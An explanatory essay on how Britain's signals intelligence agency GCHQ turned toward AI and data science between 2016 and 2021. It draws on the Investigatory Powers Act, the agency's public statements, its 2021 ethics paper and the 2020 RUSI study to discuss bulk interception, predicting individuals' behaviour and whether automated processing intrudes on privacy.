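# GCHQ's turn toward artificial intelligence and data science, 2016 to 2021

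## GCHQ in 2016: its work, its new law and its new cyber security centre

The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. It obtains intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, and helps protect British networks from attack. In 2016 it rarely mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) in public. In February 2021 GCHQ published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI, in which it wrote that AI "will be at the heart of our organisation's future".

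Most of GCHQ's work is secret, so it is hard to establish how far it moved toward AI and data science between 2016 and 2021, but a fair amount is known about where it started. In 2016 it was about to get a new law and a new public-facing cyber security centre. It already had far more data than its analysts could read, a problem it later hoped AI would ease.

### What GCHQ does

GCHQ is one of three British intelligence agencies, alongside MI5, which deals with threats inside the country, and MI6, which runs human sources abroad. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 tasks it with protecting national security and the country's economic wellbeing, and with preventing and detecting serious crime. Its staff, based mainly in Cheltenham, London and Manchester, work on terrorism, hostile states, organised crime, child sexual abuse and cyber attacks, and support British forces overseas.

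Much of this is data science, the use of statistics and computing to draw conclusions from large data sets. GCHQ has for decades hired mathematicians to do it. Machine learning is a newer way of doing it, in which software finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by a person. In GCHQ's example of planning a driving route, a conventional program finds the fastest way across the country by a method that a programmer has worked out. A machine learning program tries a huge number of possible methods on examples, such as records of past journeys, and keeps the one that does best, which engineers call a model. An agency can do a great deal of data science without any machine learning, so evidence that it does data science does not show that it uses machine learning.

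### Bulk interception and the pull of automation

Bulk interception means collecting communications in large quantities, most of them not from people under suspicion, then filtering and searching them. Of the three agencies, only GCHQ does it. The *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), by David Anderson, a barrister who was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, probably gives the fullest public description from the period. Anderson tested the operational case for bulk powers while Parliament was debating them, and he divided bulk interception into three stages.

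Internet traffic travels mostly through fibre optic cables, each carrying many separate links known as bearers. There were about 100,000 bearers in the world in 2015, according to the Intelligence and Security Committee (2015), the group of parliamentarians that oversees the agencies. GCHQ has neither the capacity nor the legal authority to tap them all, so it begins by choosing those it expects to carry the most useful traffic.

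The committee took this as a reason to reject the charge of blanket interception. Just Security, an American online forum on law and national security, found that conclusion problematic. The conclusion depends on a percentage that the committee did not publish, and even a small share of the internet is a very large amount of data. One per cent of the bearers, a purely hypothetical figure, would be 1,000 links. At 10 gigabits per second each, the capacity in one of the committee's examples, they could carry 10 terabits per second.

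GCHQ's systems then filter the traffic on the chosen bearers, using rules to keep what might have intelligence value and automatically discard much of the rest.

In the last stage GCHQ runs queries on what remains and selects items for examination. A simple query looks for a "strong selector", such as a telephone number or an email address, which the system can check for in near real time. A complex query combines several weaker clues, perhaps three or four, to make chance matches less likely. Complex queries run on far fewer bearers and involve holding material that no selector has yet picked out, which allows analysis that is impossible in near real time. Even these queries can return too many items, so analysts choose among them by experience and judgement. They never look at the vast majority of what GCHQ collects. In 2015 they read thousands of items a day, but GCHQ could not examine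 every message even from known targets.

Growing data volumes put the most strain on filtering and selection. GCHQ can limit its intake at the first stage by tapping fewer links, but each link carries more data every year, and whatever is collected must pass through the filters and then be seen by a person to be useful. GCHQ wrote in 2021 that global data volumes were almost doubling every two years. At that rate they would grow about fivefold between 2016 and 2021, and no agency could increase its number of analysts nearly that fast. Software that learned from past cases to recognise valuable traffic could, in principle, improve the filters as targets changed their habits. It could also rank query results before an analyst opened any.

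Encryption also made the information around messages (who contacted whom, when and from where) relatively more important, because more of the messages themselves became unreadable. The committee had already found, to its surprise, that GCHQ got most of the value of bulk interception from this associated information and not from the content of messages. Statistical methods work well on this kind of material.

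In one of Anderson's case studies, pattern analysis identified members of an Islamist extremist cell whom the agencies would not otherwise have discovered. In another, GCHQ used bulk data to sort about 1,600 leads after attacks in France. GCHQ told him that the agencies had found 95% of the cyber attacks they detected on Britain in the first half of 2016 only by analysing communications data from bulk interception. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reporting drew on material from bulk interception warrants. Two thirds of its highest-grade reporting from intercepted material, though, was based on the content of communications.

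These cases make a good argument for automation, but they do not show that GCHQ was using machine learning, because pattern analysis can be ordinary statistics. The internal paper on machine learning that Anderson quoted came from MI5, whose staff wrote in July 2015 that machine learning and other new techniques held "additional promise" for their data holdings. In its statement to the review, GCHQ (2016) wrote more generally of accessing the internet at scale and then dissecting it "with surgical precision".

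Anderson also noticed that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception failed. He had the impression that they thought its usefulness too obvious to need assessing. This makes later claims about AI hard to judge, because there is no published baseline for measuring improvement.

### The Snowden disclosures and the Investigatory Powers Act

The public knew little about any of this before 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, leaked documents on surveillance by GCHQ and its American counterpart, the National Security Agency. The disclosures put the agencies under pressure to explain themselves. In March 2015 the Intelligence and Security Committee accepted that much of their work had to stay secret, but argued that the public should have as much information about it as possible because it might infringe people's privacy.

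Ministers delayed the UK Government's formal reply, *Government Response to the ISC Report on Privacy and Security* (2015), until the draft Investigatory Powers Bill was out. In March 2016 the government added an "Operational Case for Bulk Powers", which GCHQ later described as the first time the British agencies had explained their work in such detail. Critics thought its examples were too general to test, and Anderson agreed. Concern about the Bill then led to his review, for which he questioned analysts, read internal documents and went through about 60 case studies.

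The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) gave that review only a cautious welcome. It objected to the rushed timetable, the presence of former agency directors on the team, and the apparent loss of any test of whether the powers were strictly necessary. Anderson defended the team's makeup on the grounds that security clearance took months, and he doubted that anyone without inside knowledge of GCHQ's systems could have challenged its engineers. His technical expert had been GCHQ's director of technology and engineering until 2005. Liberty's third objection is harder to set aside, because the government had kept safeguards and proportionality out of Anderson's remit. He concluded that bulk interception was of "vital utility" but left it to Parliament to decide whether the benefits justified the intrusion.

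Parliament passed the Investigatory Powers Act later in 2016. It covers four bulk powers, which Just Security's *The UK Snooper's Charter and the Anderson Report on Bulk Powers* lists as follows:

- bulk interception
- bulk acquisition, which means obtaining records of communications, without their content, from telecoms companies
- bulk equipment interference, which is hacking on a large scale
- bulk personal datasets, which are collections of information about many people, most of them of no interest to the agencies

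Some of these powers were already in use, on a much vaguer legal basis. Bulk interception relied on an obscure provision of a law from 2000. The government based bulk acquisition on a general power in the Telecommunications Act 1984 to give directions to telecoms companies. GCHQ had obtained data in this way since at least 2001, but the government did not admit it until November 2015. The new Act described each power openly and set conditions for its use.

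The Act also changed who approves an intrusion. Under the old law, a minister, usually the Foreign Secretary for GCHQ, signed interception warrants alone. Now an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve the minister's decision. Both must consider whether the intrusion is necessary, meaning that it serves a lawful purpose that less intrusive means cannot meet, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit outweighs the harm to privacy. To read the content of messages from someone it knows to be in Britain, GCHQ needs a targeted warrant, even if it has already collected those messages in bulk.

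The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) audits how the agencies use their powers, with help from a Technology Advisory Panel, the only major addition to the Bill that Anderson recommended. He worried that the people approving and checking warrants would fall behind the technology, and gave machine learning as an example of a development that could change both how useful bulk data is and how intrusive its use is. The rules still apply when GCHQ automates its work, because in law, collecting and filtering someone's communications interferes with their privacy even if no one looks at the result.

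The Act and the argument around it allowed GCHQ to discuss bulk data openly, though neither obliged it to adopt AI. Once the powers were in a statute, officials could talk about the difficulty of analysing large data sets without revealing that the agency held them.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

GCHQ was meanwhile setting up a public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which has led British cyber security since 2016. Robert Hannigan, who was director of GCHQ when the centre was created, described its origins in *Organising a Government for Cyber* (2019). He was very well placed to know them, but he also led the agency that gained most from the outcome.

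By his account, some 15 departments, agencies and law enforcement bodies thought they had a key role in cyber security, few of their staff had deep technical skills, and it was unclear who would take charge of an incident. Businesses got advice from too many places. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, complained about this to Hannigan and to George Osborne, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, who chaired the ministerial committee on cyber security.

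Most of the expertise was in GCHQ's older security arm, the Communications-Electronics Security Group (CESG). But CESG had limited powers and worked as a kind of consultant to government departments, with mixed results. Many people at GCHQ saw a posting there as a step backwards or down, because gathering intelligence carried more prestige. Hannigan credits his two predecessors with narrowing that gap, but judges that CESG was not ready for a public, national role at the start of the decade.

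In a speech at GCHQ on 17 November 2015, Osborne promised to replace the "alphabet soup" of agencies with a single cyber security centre that would report to GCHQ's director and have "a strong public face" (*Chancellor's speech to GCHQ on cyber security*, 2015). He said that GCHQ had dealt with 200 national security cyber incidents a month that summer, twice as many as the summer before. He also set aside £1.9 billion for cyber security over five years, almost double the previous investment.

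The £1.9 billion paid for a national plan that included police work against cyber crime, stronger defences for government systems and training for teenagers. It was never the NCSC's budget, and it is hard to say how much of it reached the centre. Hannigan himself calls the exact breakdown opaque, partly because some of the centre's capabilities draw on the intelligence agencies' shared budget. He put the centre's staff at around 740 in early 2019. The £1.9 billion is decent evidence of the priority that ministers gave to cyber security, but it can't be used to estimate what GCHQ spent on data science or AI.

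Many departments would have preferred to house the existing bodies together under a coordinator, as Australia did at the time, and so keep control of their own staff. Ministers instead put the centre inside GCHQ because it had the skills, the secret data and the advanced analytical tools to use that data. In practice, GCHQ was the body that detected the most sophisticated attacks. Foreign intelligence services would also share information more readily with an agency they already trusted. The head of MI5 helped settle the matter by handing over his own cyber staff.

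Some in government feared that, after Snowden, companies would not want to work with a body under GCHQ. Hannigan writes that industry was "universally" in favour. He offers no survey to support so strong a claim, though it fits with Carney's complaint that companies wanted one competent adviser.

The NCSC started work in shadow form in 2016, and the Queen formally opened its headquarters on 14 February 2017. The building is part of a commercial development in Victoria, central London, and most of the work there is unclassified. Staff from private companies work alongside officials under the Industry 100 scheme. The centre's experts publish blogs explaining their technical advice, mostly anonymously, and invite other specialists to disagree. Hannigan thought this took some self-confidence from people used to working in secret. Several hundred of their colleagues remained in high-security buildings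 in Cheltenham and elsewhere.

Some of the growth in GCHQ's public statements about AI after 2016 may reflect a greater willingness to talk rather than a change in what its analysts were doing. The agency had just acquired a large communications department, a technical blog and a habit of talking to industry, so it was likely to say more about almost every technology it used. This openness was also uneven, because the NCSC could publish figures for its defensive work, including its programme of automated measures, Active Cyber Defence, while the intelligence side could safely publish far fewer.

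The main events, from the draft law to the end of the period, are these:

- **November 2015:** The government publishes the draft Investigatory Powers Bill on the 4th, and Osborne announces the new cyber centre on the 17th.
- **19 August 2016:** The government publishes the *Bulk Powers Review*.
- **By the end of 2016:** Parliament has passed the Investigatory Powers Act, and the NCSC has started work.
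- **14 February 2017:** The Queen opens the NCSC's headquarters.
- **2017:** Jeremy Fleming succeeds Hannigan as director of GCHQ.
- **April 2020:** The Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, publishes a study of AI and national security that GCHQ commissioned.
- **February 2021:** GCHQ publishes its paper on the ethics of AI.
- **March 2021:** The government publishes the Integrated Review, its review of security, defence, development and foreign policy.

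The evidence for what changed between 2016 and 2021 comes from GCHQ's own statements, interviews for the 2020 study, and records of partnerships, staff, software and cyber defence.

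## What GCHQ's leaders said about AI, 2017 to 2021

Jeremy Fleming, a career MI5 officer, became director of GCHQ in the spring of 2017. He had been MI5's deputy director general since 2013, according to Counter Terror Business' *Fleming announced as new GCHQ director*. Soon after his appointment he asked to meet some of GCHQ's best data scientists. Four years later, in the foreword to GCHQ's paper on the ethics of AI, he described their existing work as "eye-opening" and recalled that they were clearly excited about what AI could do for future operations.

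Fleming's recollection suggests that GCHQ's specialists took AI seriously by 2017. But he recounted it in a paper meant to explain why GCHQ was adopting AI, and he did not say whether any of the work he saw used machine learning. His public statements at the time were mostly about other things.

### Cyber security comes first, 2017 and 2018

Fleming set out his plans for the agency in the Sunday Telegraph on 8 October 2017. Global Government Forum's *Preventing cyber crime is central to GCHQ's mission, says chief* (2017) quotes much of the article, though none of the quoted passages mentions AI. Fleming wanted GCHQ's mission to include protecting the "digital homeland" (keeping citizens safe and free online) as much as foreign intelligence and counter-terrorism. He admitted that the NCSC's open way of working could feel "deeply challenging" to an agency used to secrecy, but he welcomed it.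 He also credited GCHQ's data and analytical capabilities with helping the NCSC to prevent attacks.

Fleming gave his first public speech as director on 12 April 2018, at the NCSC's annual conference in Manchester. The full text, GCHQ's *Speech at CyberUK18* (2018), covers Russia's nerve agent attack in Salisbury, criminal malware, online child abuse and the need for a more diverse workforce. He did not use the words "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning". His only reference to AI was a joke that, as an optimist about technology, he had never feared Skynet or HAL, the murderous computers of the Terminator films and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The technologies he said excited him were connected devices, 5G mobile networks, augmented reality, and the use of analytics in health care and social services.

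It seems more likely that Fleming left AI out because he did not yet want the public to associate it with GCHQ than because the subject was secret. In the same speech he announced that GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence had conducted a major offensive cyber campaign against Daesh, also known as Islamic State, to suppress its propaganda and hinder its attacks. A general remark about machine learning would surely have been less sensitive.

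That had begun to change by August 2018, when Fleming named AI in a Sunday Times article, alongside data analysis, 5G, the internet of things and quantum computing. He called for "honest, mature conversations" about how new technologies could affect society, to be held while engineers were still developing them. Technology journalist Bobby Hellard quotes the article in *GCHQ: 5G could open doors to 'cyber rogues'*.

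AI was probably not the most pressing item on his list. Hellard took the article to be about 5G, as the headline shows. Davies (2018), in *5G could open us up to digital terrorism*, picked out Fleming's argument that governments could have "responsible access" to encrypted communications without a general back door. Davies suspected that Fleming used friendly words such as "collaboration" to justify more access to people's private lives. In 2021, GCHQ reprinted the line about honest conversations to support a public debate on AI, which gave it a narrower meaning than it had in 2018.

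### Killworth makes the case for AI, January 2019

Paul Killworth, GCHQ's deputy director for strategic policy, made the first of these statements to deal mainly with AI, speaking on the record at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) on 21 January 2019. "Either we adapt to start using new techniques, or we become irrelevant," he said, according to RUSI's *A New Generation of Intelligence*.

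Killworth used Active Cyber Defence as his example. He could not believe that GCHQ would still be doing this work in the future "without greater use of AI". The word "greater" could mean that the programme already used some AI, but he did not describe a system in operation. He otherwise spoke of a "potential" to use machine learning and of what GCHQ would have to do to keep up.

He was unusually direct about why GCHQ wanted to discuss the subject in public. He said the agency had learned from the Snowden affair that it had to engage with academics, technologists and interest groups when it adopted new ways of working. Without debate there would be no trust, and without trust GCHQ would eventually lose the laws and powers it depends on. This is a reasonable argument for openness, but it also means GCHQ had its own interest in how the public saw its use of AI.

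Alexander Babuta, the RUSI researcher who wrote up the event, thought AI might reduce intrusion because analysts would need to read less of people's personal data. But collection and filtering are intrusions too. Babuta also pointed out that the Investigatory Powers Act contains no restrictions or safeguards specific to AI.

Fleming was slower to take up the theme. On 25 February 2019 he gave a lecture in Singapore on what makes a country a "cyber power". His answer had three parts:

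- It must protect its citizens, businesses and institutions online.
- It must have laws, regulation and ethics that earn public trust.
- It must be able to disrupt or destroy an adversary's systems in extreme cases, within international law.

The long extracts in Computer Weekly's *Cyber power needs wider discussion, says GCHQ director* cover 5G, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and China's place in world technology, but do not mention AI. The Register's *China's tech giants are a security threat to the UK* (2019) objected to the phrase "digital homeland", which Fleming had used again. Its reporter thought the phrase implied that the internet should have national borders, a view the article associated with China and Russia. GCHQ kept the phrase, and in 2021 explained it as the infrastructure and online services that modern life depends on.

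In *Jeremy Fleming Speech At CYBERUK 2019*, given at the NCSC's conference in Glasgow in April, Fleming (2019) described Active Cyber Defence at some length and invited large companies to help turn it into a "whole-of-nation, automated cyber defence system". Automation of this sort can run on fixed rules, such as a list of harmful websites to block. Killworth had said three months earlier that the programme would need AI, but Fleming, his director, did not mention AI when describing its future. He mentioned AI only once in the speech, as one of three subjects on which GCHQ had started to bring its expertise closer to government policymaking.

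### The essay of October 2019

Killworth and a GCHQ colleague, Jo Cavan, set out the agency's reasoning more fully in an October 2019 essay for about:intel, an online forum on intelligence and surveillance. The forum had asked whether AI would solve the "information overload" of intelligence agencies. Killworth and Cavan answered that it would help a great deal with some tasks and very little with others.

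They described AI as a form of machine learning, which reverses the more common view that machine learning is a branch of AI. In practice they meant software that uses what it has learned to automate or assist part of a process. Such software needs large amounts of training data, a lot of computing power and good data science. They wrote that the mathematics was mostly decades old and that growth in data and computing had made it usable.

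The case for AI begins with the growing volume of online traffic. Automated systems had outnumbered people online for more than a decade, and billions of connected appliances and sensors were about to add to the traffic. But Cavan and Killworth traced complaints of overload back to the telegraph in the mid-nineteenth century and expected them to continue for another hundred years. They argued that what people call overload is often the strain of keeping up with fast and complicated change, and that more processing would help less with that strain than with the volume of data.

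They therefore proposed using AI for what it does best, which is narrow, well-defined problems for which it has all the necessary data and feedback, such as sorting seized media for images of child sexual exploitation, running a data centre's cooling efficiently and spotting unusual activity on a network. People would keep the work that needs creative thought, relationships with partners, decisions and value judgements. GCHQ was still "working out how it might" automate or assist its existing processes, which suggests this work was at an early stage.

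Cavan and Killworth wrote that AI would be "central to our future", but in the essay they also described where it fails. AI draws poor conclusions when a problem depends on wider context, or when the past is a bad guide to the future, and the two officials conceded that national security often involves such problems. A model trained on thousands of past attacks may recognise the next ordinary one, but it can't be relied on to predict a change in a hostile state's strategy.

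They also expected GCHQ to place controls on "black boxes", systems that learn on their own and whose workings people cannot follow, even when these were analytically powerful. If software recommended which seized files an analyst should open first, GCHQ would want to explain the mathematics and data behind the recommendation and show that the whole process was reasonable and ethical. Explaining the mathematics and data is hard with some of the most effective methods. GCHQ acknowledged in 2021 that people could not always fully assess how deep learning, which passes data through many layers of simple processing units, had reached a conclusion.

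### The paper of February 2021

GCHQ placed AI "at the heart" of its future in its paper on ethics. Cavan and Killworth had used nearly the same words sixteen months earlier, but the ethics paper added a foreword signed by the director, examples from the agency's own missions, and a set of rules it was writing for its software developers.

GCHQ adopted augmented intelligence, an approach that RUSI and other research partners advocated, in which AI gathers and flags material and a human analyst makes the decision. It judged that AI was not yet good enough to make independent decisions from predictions about people's behaviour or motives. The commitment to human decisions was fairly firm for judgements about individuals but much looser in cyber defence, because a firewall that needs a person's approval for each response will often act too late.

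GCHQ pictured AI at work on four problems:

- In cyber security, software could learn the normal patterns of activity on a network, flag anomalies such as suspicious emails or unusual blocks of data, and help to trace malicious software to its origin.
- In protecting children online, it could look for signs of grooming in chat rooms, track offenders who hide behind several accounts, and spare analysts from seeing some of the most disturbing images.
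- Against the trafficking of drugs, weapons and people, it could map criminal networks, follow long chains of payments and predict the delivery of illegal cargoes.
- Against disinformation by foreign states, it could check claims against trusted sources, detect faked video and find the "troll farms" where false stories start.

GCHQ used the word "could" ten times in these four descriptions, including to introduce every set of examples. It described no tools already in use. The closest it came was mentioning that it had been working with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on a plan for research into AI for cyber defence. It wrote about its adversaries in the present tense, reporting that a growing number of states "are using" AI to spread disinformation.

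The repeated use of "could" may mean that GCHQ didn't have the tools, or that it had some and preferred not to confirm them, since a trafficker who knows that software is following his payments can change how he pays. The 2019 essay fits the first explanation because it discusses working out what to automate, while the paper's promise to protect "true operational secrets" fits the second. Both are probably true of different parts of the agency, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell which parts.

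The rules for developers were also unfinished in February 2021. GCHQ wrote that it was "developing" a governance system that would include a code of practice, training for staff at all levels, and a way to refer unusual or difficult uses of AI upwards for review. It also promised to keep a plan for the whole life of each AI system, because a model that detected malware well a few years ago may do badly against today's malware. These measures were still mostly commitments, but they are sensible and specific enough for overseers to ask about later.

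### The Integrated Review and the question of cause

Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the Integrated Review on 26 February 2020, but the pandemic delayed its publication until March 2021, as Strachan recounts in *Global Britain in a competitive age*. GCHQ's paper can look like a by-product of the review.

The government gave Parliament the first result of the Integrated Review on 19 November 2020. Johnson (2020), in *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, complained that governments had "trimmed and cheese-pared" the defence budget for decades and promised an increase of £16.5 billion over four years. The plans included a new agency dedicated to AI, according to John O'Groat Journal's *PM sets out £16.5bn of defence spending*. Johnson also confirmed that a National Cyber Force was already operating against terrorists, criminals and hostile states. The force is a partnership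 between GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence, according to the technology site The Stack, so this part of the announcement concerned GCHQ directly. The rest was mainly about the armed forces, so neither the £16.5 billion nor the AI agency is evidence of GCHQ's own spending on AI.

The UK Government published the full review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, on 16 March 2021. It included the aim of giving Britain a leading edge in AI by 2030, but covered cyber power at greater length. The Stack counted 156 uses of "cyber" in the review and quoted a promise to make more routine use of the National Cyber Force's offensive tools against adversaries.

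GCHQ published its paper on 25 February, 19 days before the review. But Killworth spoke at RUSI thirteen months before Johnson announced the review, and the essay appeared four months before the announcement, so the review can't have prompted GCHQ to start talking about AI. It may well have influenced when the 2021 paper came out and how ambitious it sounded, because GCHQ "supported the development" of the review and presumably knew what was coming.

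GCHQ probably had some influence on ministers. Dominic Raab, the Foreign Secretary, told the NCSC's 2021 conference that a modern cyber power needs strong defences, offensive capabilities and diplomatic influence. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *The UK's Integrated Review and the future of cyber*, this drew heavily on Fleming's Singapore lecture. Raab's points on defence and offence closely match Fleming's, but the match is weaker on the third element, which was diplomatic influence for Raab and law and ethics for Fleming. The overlap also concerns cyber power in general, so it is poor evidence that GCHQ shaped the government's policy on AI.

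GCHQ had other reasons to publish in early 2021. Britain chaired the G7 group of rich democracies that year, and Fleming wrote that GCHQ would be closely involved in its technology events. GCHQ also expected the statutory review of the Investigatory Powers Act in 2021. Given what Killworth had said about trust and legal powers, the coming review made it a good time to show that the agency could handle a new technology responsibly. It's hard to say how much each reason mattered.

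### Ethics or human rights law

An article on about:intel soon after publication praised the paper as a step towards openness, then raised two objections to it.

One criticism was that GCHQ had offered vague ethics where human rights law would have given it concrete tests. GCHQ said of fairness that "we all know when we experience it", but that we would struggle to define it. The critics said that ethics has no agreed definition of harm and no procedure for identifying or correcting it. Under human rights law, officials would ask which rights a particular tool affects and whether it violates them, with decades of court decisions to guide them. The law's obligations apply from design through to use, and people whose rights the state has violated can seek a remedy. The critics recommended full human rights impact assessments, which could end in a decision not to use a tool. They did not want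 to discard ethics, and they accepted that the law has no ready answer to everything AI might do.

The critics also worried that GCHQ judged whether a measure was "necessary" by asking only if it had another way to get the information it needed. That would be too narrow, since the legal test is whether a measure is necessary *in a democratic society*. An AI tool might be the only way to get some information and still do more damage to people's rights than a democracy should accept.

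GCHQ's stated position partly meets this second point. Its staff assess necessity and proportionality when they consider using operational data to train and test AI software, and again when they apply the software to operational data. IPCO can audit these assessments. The first assessment matters because training can require large amounts of data about people of no intelligence interest, and a check on the finished tool alone would miss that intrusion. Elsewhere in the paper, GCHQ extends the proportionality test from privacy to "other rights", which covers some of what the critics wanted.

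The first objection is stronger. GCHQ treated discrimination mainly as an ethical problem, although it is also a legal one. GCHQ did not publish an example assessment, even an invented one, and outsiders cannot tell how often an assessment leads staff to abandon a project.

GCHQ described these assessments in the present tense, which suggests that by 2021 its staff had at least considered training software on operational data. This is about as close as its leaders came to describing current practice. Their statements are good evidence of what they wanted from AI and how they wanted the public to think about it, but poor evidence of what they had built. An agency could have published the same paper whether it had dozens of models in daily use or a few prototypes.

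## What the 2020 study of the intelligence agencies found

GCHQ also paid for an outside study of how Britain's three intelligence agencies could use AI, and of the legal and ethical problems that might follow. RUSI published the study, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, 2020), on 27 April 2020, ten months before GCHQ's own paper on ethics. The researchers had "unprecedented access to British intelligence", according to the BBC's *UK spies will need artificial intelligence*.

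The 2020 study drew mainly on confidential interviews and focus groups with people from across the national security community. It also drew on consultations with police forces, military organisations, private companies, academics, lawyers and civil society groups, and on a review of the published literature.

One of the agencies that the study examined paid for it, which raises an obvious concern about its independence. RUSI says that it keeps full editorial independence and that funders do not influence its findings. Babuta and colleagues omitted or sanitised some material in consultation with their project partners, though they wrote that this had no effect on their conclusions. That may well be true, but a reader can't check it. They did not publish how many people they spoke to, how many of them worked at GCHQ, or the questions they asked, and they warned that they could not always give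 a source for a finding.

The study is good evidence of what well-informed people around 2020 thought AI could do for the agencies, but much weaker evidence of what GCHQ was doing, because Babuta and colleagues mostly described possible uses and treated the three agencies together. To describe how GCHQ actually handled bulk data, they cited Anderson's 2016 review and IPCO's latest annual report, both already public.

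### Three uses for AI

Babuta and colleagues expected the most immediate gains to come from office work, such as personnel management, finance, logistics, room bookings and routine background checks. They also included compliance. Software could search an agency's database logs for signs of improper use, an idea they took from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. This would leave overseers more time for difficult technical questions. Most of the work they listed is administration that any large organisation could automate. Even if GCHQ had automated all of it, that would be little evidence of how the agency produced intelligence.

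In cyber security, the main argument for AI was its speed. Older antivirus software compares files with a list of known threats, while a machine learning system can detect suspicious features in a program that nobody has seen before. Other systems respond in real time to unusual network traffic. The same approach might expose an insider misusing an agency's systems. Software could also keep checking a user's identity from how they use a mouse or compose sentences.

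The researchers gave no test results for any of these tools, and for the claim about unseen threats they quoted Darktrace, a company that sells AI cyber defence. They also pointed out that an attacker could tamper with the training data to teach a defensive system to treat a particular piece of malware as harmless.

The researchers focused mainly on augmented intelligence, which leaves the decision to an analyst. Language and image processing offered clear benefits. Software could transcribe intercepted calls, translate them, identify the speakers and make large collections of recordings searchable. It could also match faces in video, reduce long footage to the frames where something changed, and spare analysts from watching violence or sexual abuse. The researchers cited GPT-2, a model that the American company OpenAI had announced in February 2019, as an example of rapid progress in language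 software.

AI could also help triage bulk data, for instance by finding connections across several data sets faster than a person could. Babuta and colleagues firmly distinguished flagging content for an analyst to read from predicting, based on someone's behaviour, that they are dangerous.

Analysis of individuals' behaviour can easily cross that line. An agency might want to use it to detect disloyal staff, threats to people in public life, people who could be persuaded to become informants, or terrorists who have not yet acted.

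### The case against predicting individuals

After the 2017 attacks in London and Manchester, MI5 and counterterrorism police already wanted to get better at using data to detect worrying activity, including activity by people they had stopped investigating or had never heard of. Anderson reviewed their progress in June 2019 and wrote that behavioural analytics was "here to stay". He thought it might uncover new leads as well as help them better assess existing ones.

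Babuta and colleagues were much more sceptical about using AI to predict an individual's behaviour, for instance to assess the risk of terrorism, and concluded that it was neither feasible nor desirable. This is some reassurance about their independence, since a study written to please the agencies would probably have been more favourable to the idea.

They had three main reasons. Terrorist attacks are rare, so a model has far fewer past cases to learn from than it would for other violent crime. Attackers differ widely in background, behaviour and motive, and researchers have found no consistent profile. The psychologist John Monahan, whom they quoted, thought individual risk assessment was impossible without valid risk factors, which research had largely failed to find. Finally, a statistical model may discard the details that matter most in a particular case because they were not significant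 in past ones.

Because attackers are rare, even a very good model would flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, using invented figures rather than the study's, that 20,000 people are under some suspicion and 10 of them will carry out an attack. A model that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else will raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, and miss one attacker. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are dangerous. To reduce the false alarms to nine, the model could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 2,200. And with so few past attackers to test it on, nobody could be confident that the 90% figure was right.

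The same test looks more useful for sorting cases. It cuts the list from 20,000 names to about 1,000 and keeps nine of the ten attackers on it, which could help analysts who then examine each case properly. But about 1,000 harmless people would come under closer scrutiny, and the tenth attacker might get less attention than before.

Studies since the 1950s have found that statistical forecasts usually beat unstructured expert judgement in many fields. Babuta and colleagues replied that average accuracy across a group can be very misleading about one person, and that the best assessments of violence risk leave some room for professional judgement. They also cited a large collaborative project in which machine learning predicted people's life outcomes only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

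Analysts may not be much good at predicting terrorism either, but they can consider facts missing from the training data and answer for their decisions. This works only if they are willing to overrule the software. Babuta and colleagues warned that staff might come to defer to it, which would make the decision effectively automated.

### Whether software intrudes less than a person

AI might reduce intrusion by leaving analysts with less personal data to read, as Babuta had suggested in 2019. It might also pick targets more precisely, so that fewer people are investigated by mistake.

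The opposing view is that collecting, storing and processing the data is itself the intrusion, whether a person or a machine does it. The European Court of Human Rights has long tended toward this view. Ronja Kniep, a critic of intelligence agencies' use of AI who contributed to about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, went further, arguing that if automatic storage is already a violation, algorithmic analysis that goes beyond a keyword search must be a greater one.

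Liberty and the government had disputed much the same point in a 2019 court case about bulk powers. Both accepted that privacy was affected from the moment the state obtained the data, but the government argued that there was no "meaningful" intrusion until it selected data for examination. Liberty called this position "dangerous and artificial".

Babuta and colleagues did not settle the dispute, but advised against assuming that automated processing is inherently less intrusive. AI might let an agency process material it would otherwise have left alone for lack of staff or suitable tools. A software error could also lead people to take the wrong action against someone, which is a more serious intrusion than the original scan.

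AI's effect on intrusion seems to depend largely on what an agency does with the time it saves. AI would probably reduce intrusion overall if GCHQ collected the same amount of data and its analysts read less of it. But if GCHQ used the time to process data about many more people, total intrusion could rise even though each analyst read less. In 2025, Brian Leveson, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, said AI could let investigations cover far more people than was ever possible before, according to Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*.

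In the *Bridges* case (2020), about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that the effect on a passer-by whose face matched nobody on the watchlist was negligible, and that it was no more serious because many other people experienced it too. Critics replied that such a system in effect puts whole groups under surveillance, which a court will miss if it considers one person at a time.

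The lawyers and officials who advise on these powers still disagreed some years later. For *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (2023), Janjeva, Calder and Oswald spoke to 14 people in government, law enforcement and legal practice. One government lawyer thought it important that machines make the first selection without anyone being aware of the content. A police lawyer was less sure and preferred to start from the rule that a computer should not do anything a person would not be allowed to do.

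### Approving collection and approving analysis

Babuta and colleagues also found a gap in how the agencies get approval. Authorisation under the Investigatory Powers Act centres on obtaining data, and much less on what happens to it afterwards. But later analysis can make the intrusion greater. Records collected to trace one suspect's contacts might, with better software, reveal the habits and friendships of everyone in them. IPCO's technology advisers gave a similar warning in 2018, saying that AI would make it harder to know what analysis an agency had done and calling for constant reassessment.

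Existing requirements narrowed this gap. GCHQ's analysts already had to write down why each query of bulk data was necessary and proportionate, and IPCO reported in its review of 2018 that these statements met the required standard. Janjeva and colleagues later argued that the Act requires continuing assessment, because selection for examination must be proportionate "in all the circumstances", whether a person or a machine does the selecting.

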